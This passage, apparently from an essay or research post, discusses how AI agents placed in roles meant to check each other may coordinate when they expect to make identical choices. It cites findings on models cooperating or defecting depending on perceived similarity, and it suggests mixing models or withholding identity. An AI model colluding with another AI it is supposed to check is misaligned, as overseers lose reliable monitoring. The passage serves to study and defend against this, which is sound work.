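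One response is to use different models for roles that are supposed to check each other. This may do little about shared errors, but it gives the agents less reason to expect identical choices. Withholding the other agent's identity is easier, and nearly all of Kundu and colleagues' models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. But agents may still infer that they are similar. After reading one another's answers and reasoning, the models generally rated themselves as highly similar, even on a test of expert knowledge where their answers often differed.
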